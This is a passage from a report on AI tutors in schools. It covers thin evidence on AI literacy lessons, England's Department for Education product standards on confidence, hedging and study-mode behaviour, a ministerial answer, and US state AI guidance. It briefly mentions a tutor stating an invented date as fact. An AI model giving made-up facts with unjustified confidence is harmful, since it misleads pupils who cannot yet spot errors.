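There is little good evidence on whether any of these lessons work. POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology research, finds that robust evidence on AI teaching is lacking and much of the recent literature consists of small projects with self-reported outcomes. *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy* (Gaines, 2026) describes research on how AI can help students as extremely limited, even though chatbots already give feedback on students' work in some US districts. Researchers could test the lessons better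 by giving pupils a mix of right and wrong answers some weeks later and counting how many of each they accept. If pupils rejected more of both, they would have become more sceptical without getting better at finding errors.

### What official guidance asks for

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out product safety standards, updated in January 2026, for companies that supply schools and colleges. The section on cognitive development says a product should behave much like a study mode, starting with hints, asking learners for their own ideas and showing a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers when learners let it do their thinking.

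The standards don't require a product to signal uncertainty about its answers or to abstain. The closest rule, in the section on manipulation, is that products should not mislead users or portray "absolute, or unjustified confidence". A tutor that states an invented date as fact arguably breaks this rule. But the standards don't explain how to tell when confidence is unjustified, so a supplier might reasonably think a permanent disclaimer is enough. Teachers should receive reports on how long each pupil uses a product, but the standards don't require similar reports on wrong answers. Products must record prompts and replies, so a school could check those records for errors.

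One rule in the standards may make hedging less effective. Products are supposed to avoid "I-statements" such as "I think", so that children don't treat software as a person. The aim is sensible, but the hedges that clearly helped people in *I'm Not Sure, But…* were in the first person. A product could instead warn the pupil that an answer may be wrong and name the textbook page to check. This would satisfy the rule and give a beginner something to do, but it needs testing with pupils to see whether it works as well.

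Parallel Parliament's *Education* (2026) records a question asking the UK government whether it had assessed how incorrect information in AI learning resources and tutoring might affect children's attainment. The minister, Olivia Bailey, replied in March 2026 that trials of AI tutoring were producing evidence on attainment, and pointed to the updated standards. Her reply contained no assessment of incorrect information.

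Gecker and Bynum report that 37 US states have published AI guidance that schools can base their policies on. South Carolina has not, so the Charleston district wrote its own policy. Utah has gone further than most states. Its law requires school districts to have AI policies by July 2027, and over the past year the state's AI education specialist, Matt Winters, led training for more than 7,000 teachers, almost a third of those in Utah's public schools. The training covers hallucinations along with bias and privacy.

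Such policies and training mostly govern what teachers and pupils do, and a pupil who follows every rule may still be unable to recognise a wrong answer. Purchasing gives a state more influence over the product itself. Winters has negotiated privacy agreements and discounts with suppliers on behalf of Utah's schools. The state could use the same negotiations to require each supplier to report how often its tool hedges or abstains, separately for questions it would get wrong and questions it would get right.
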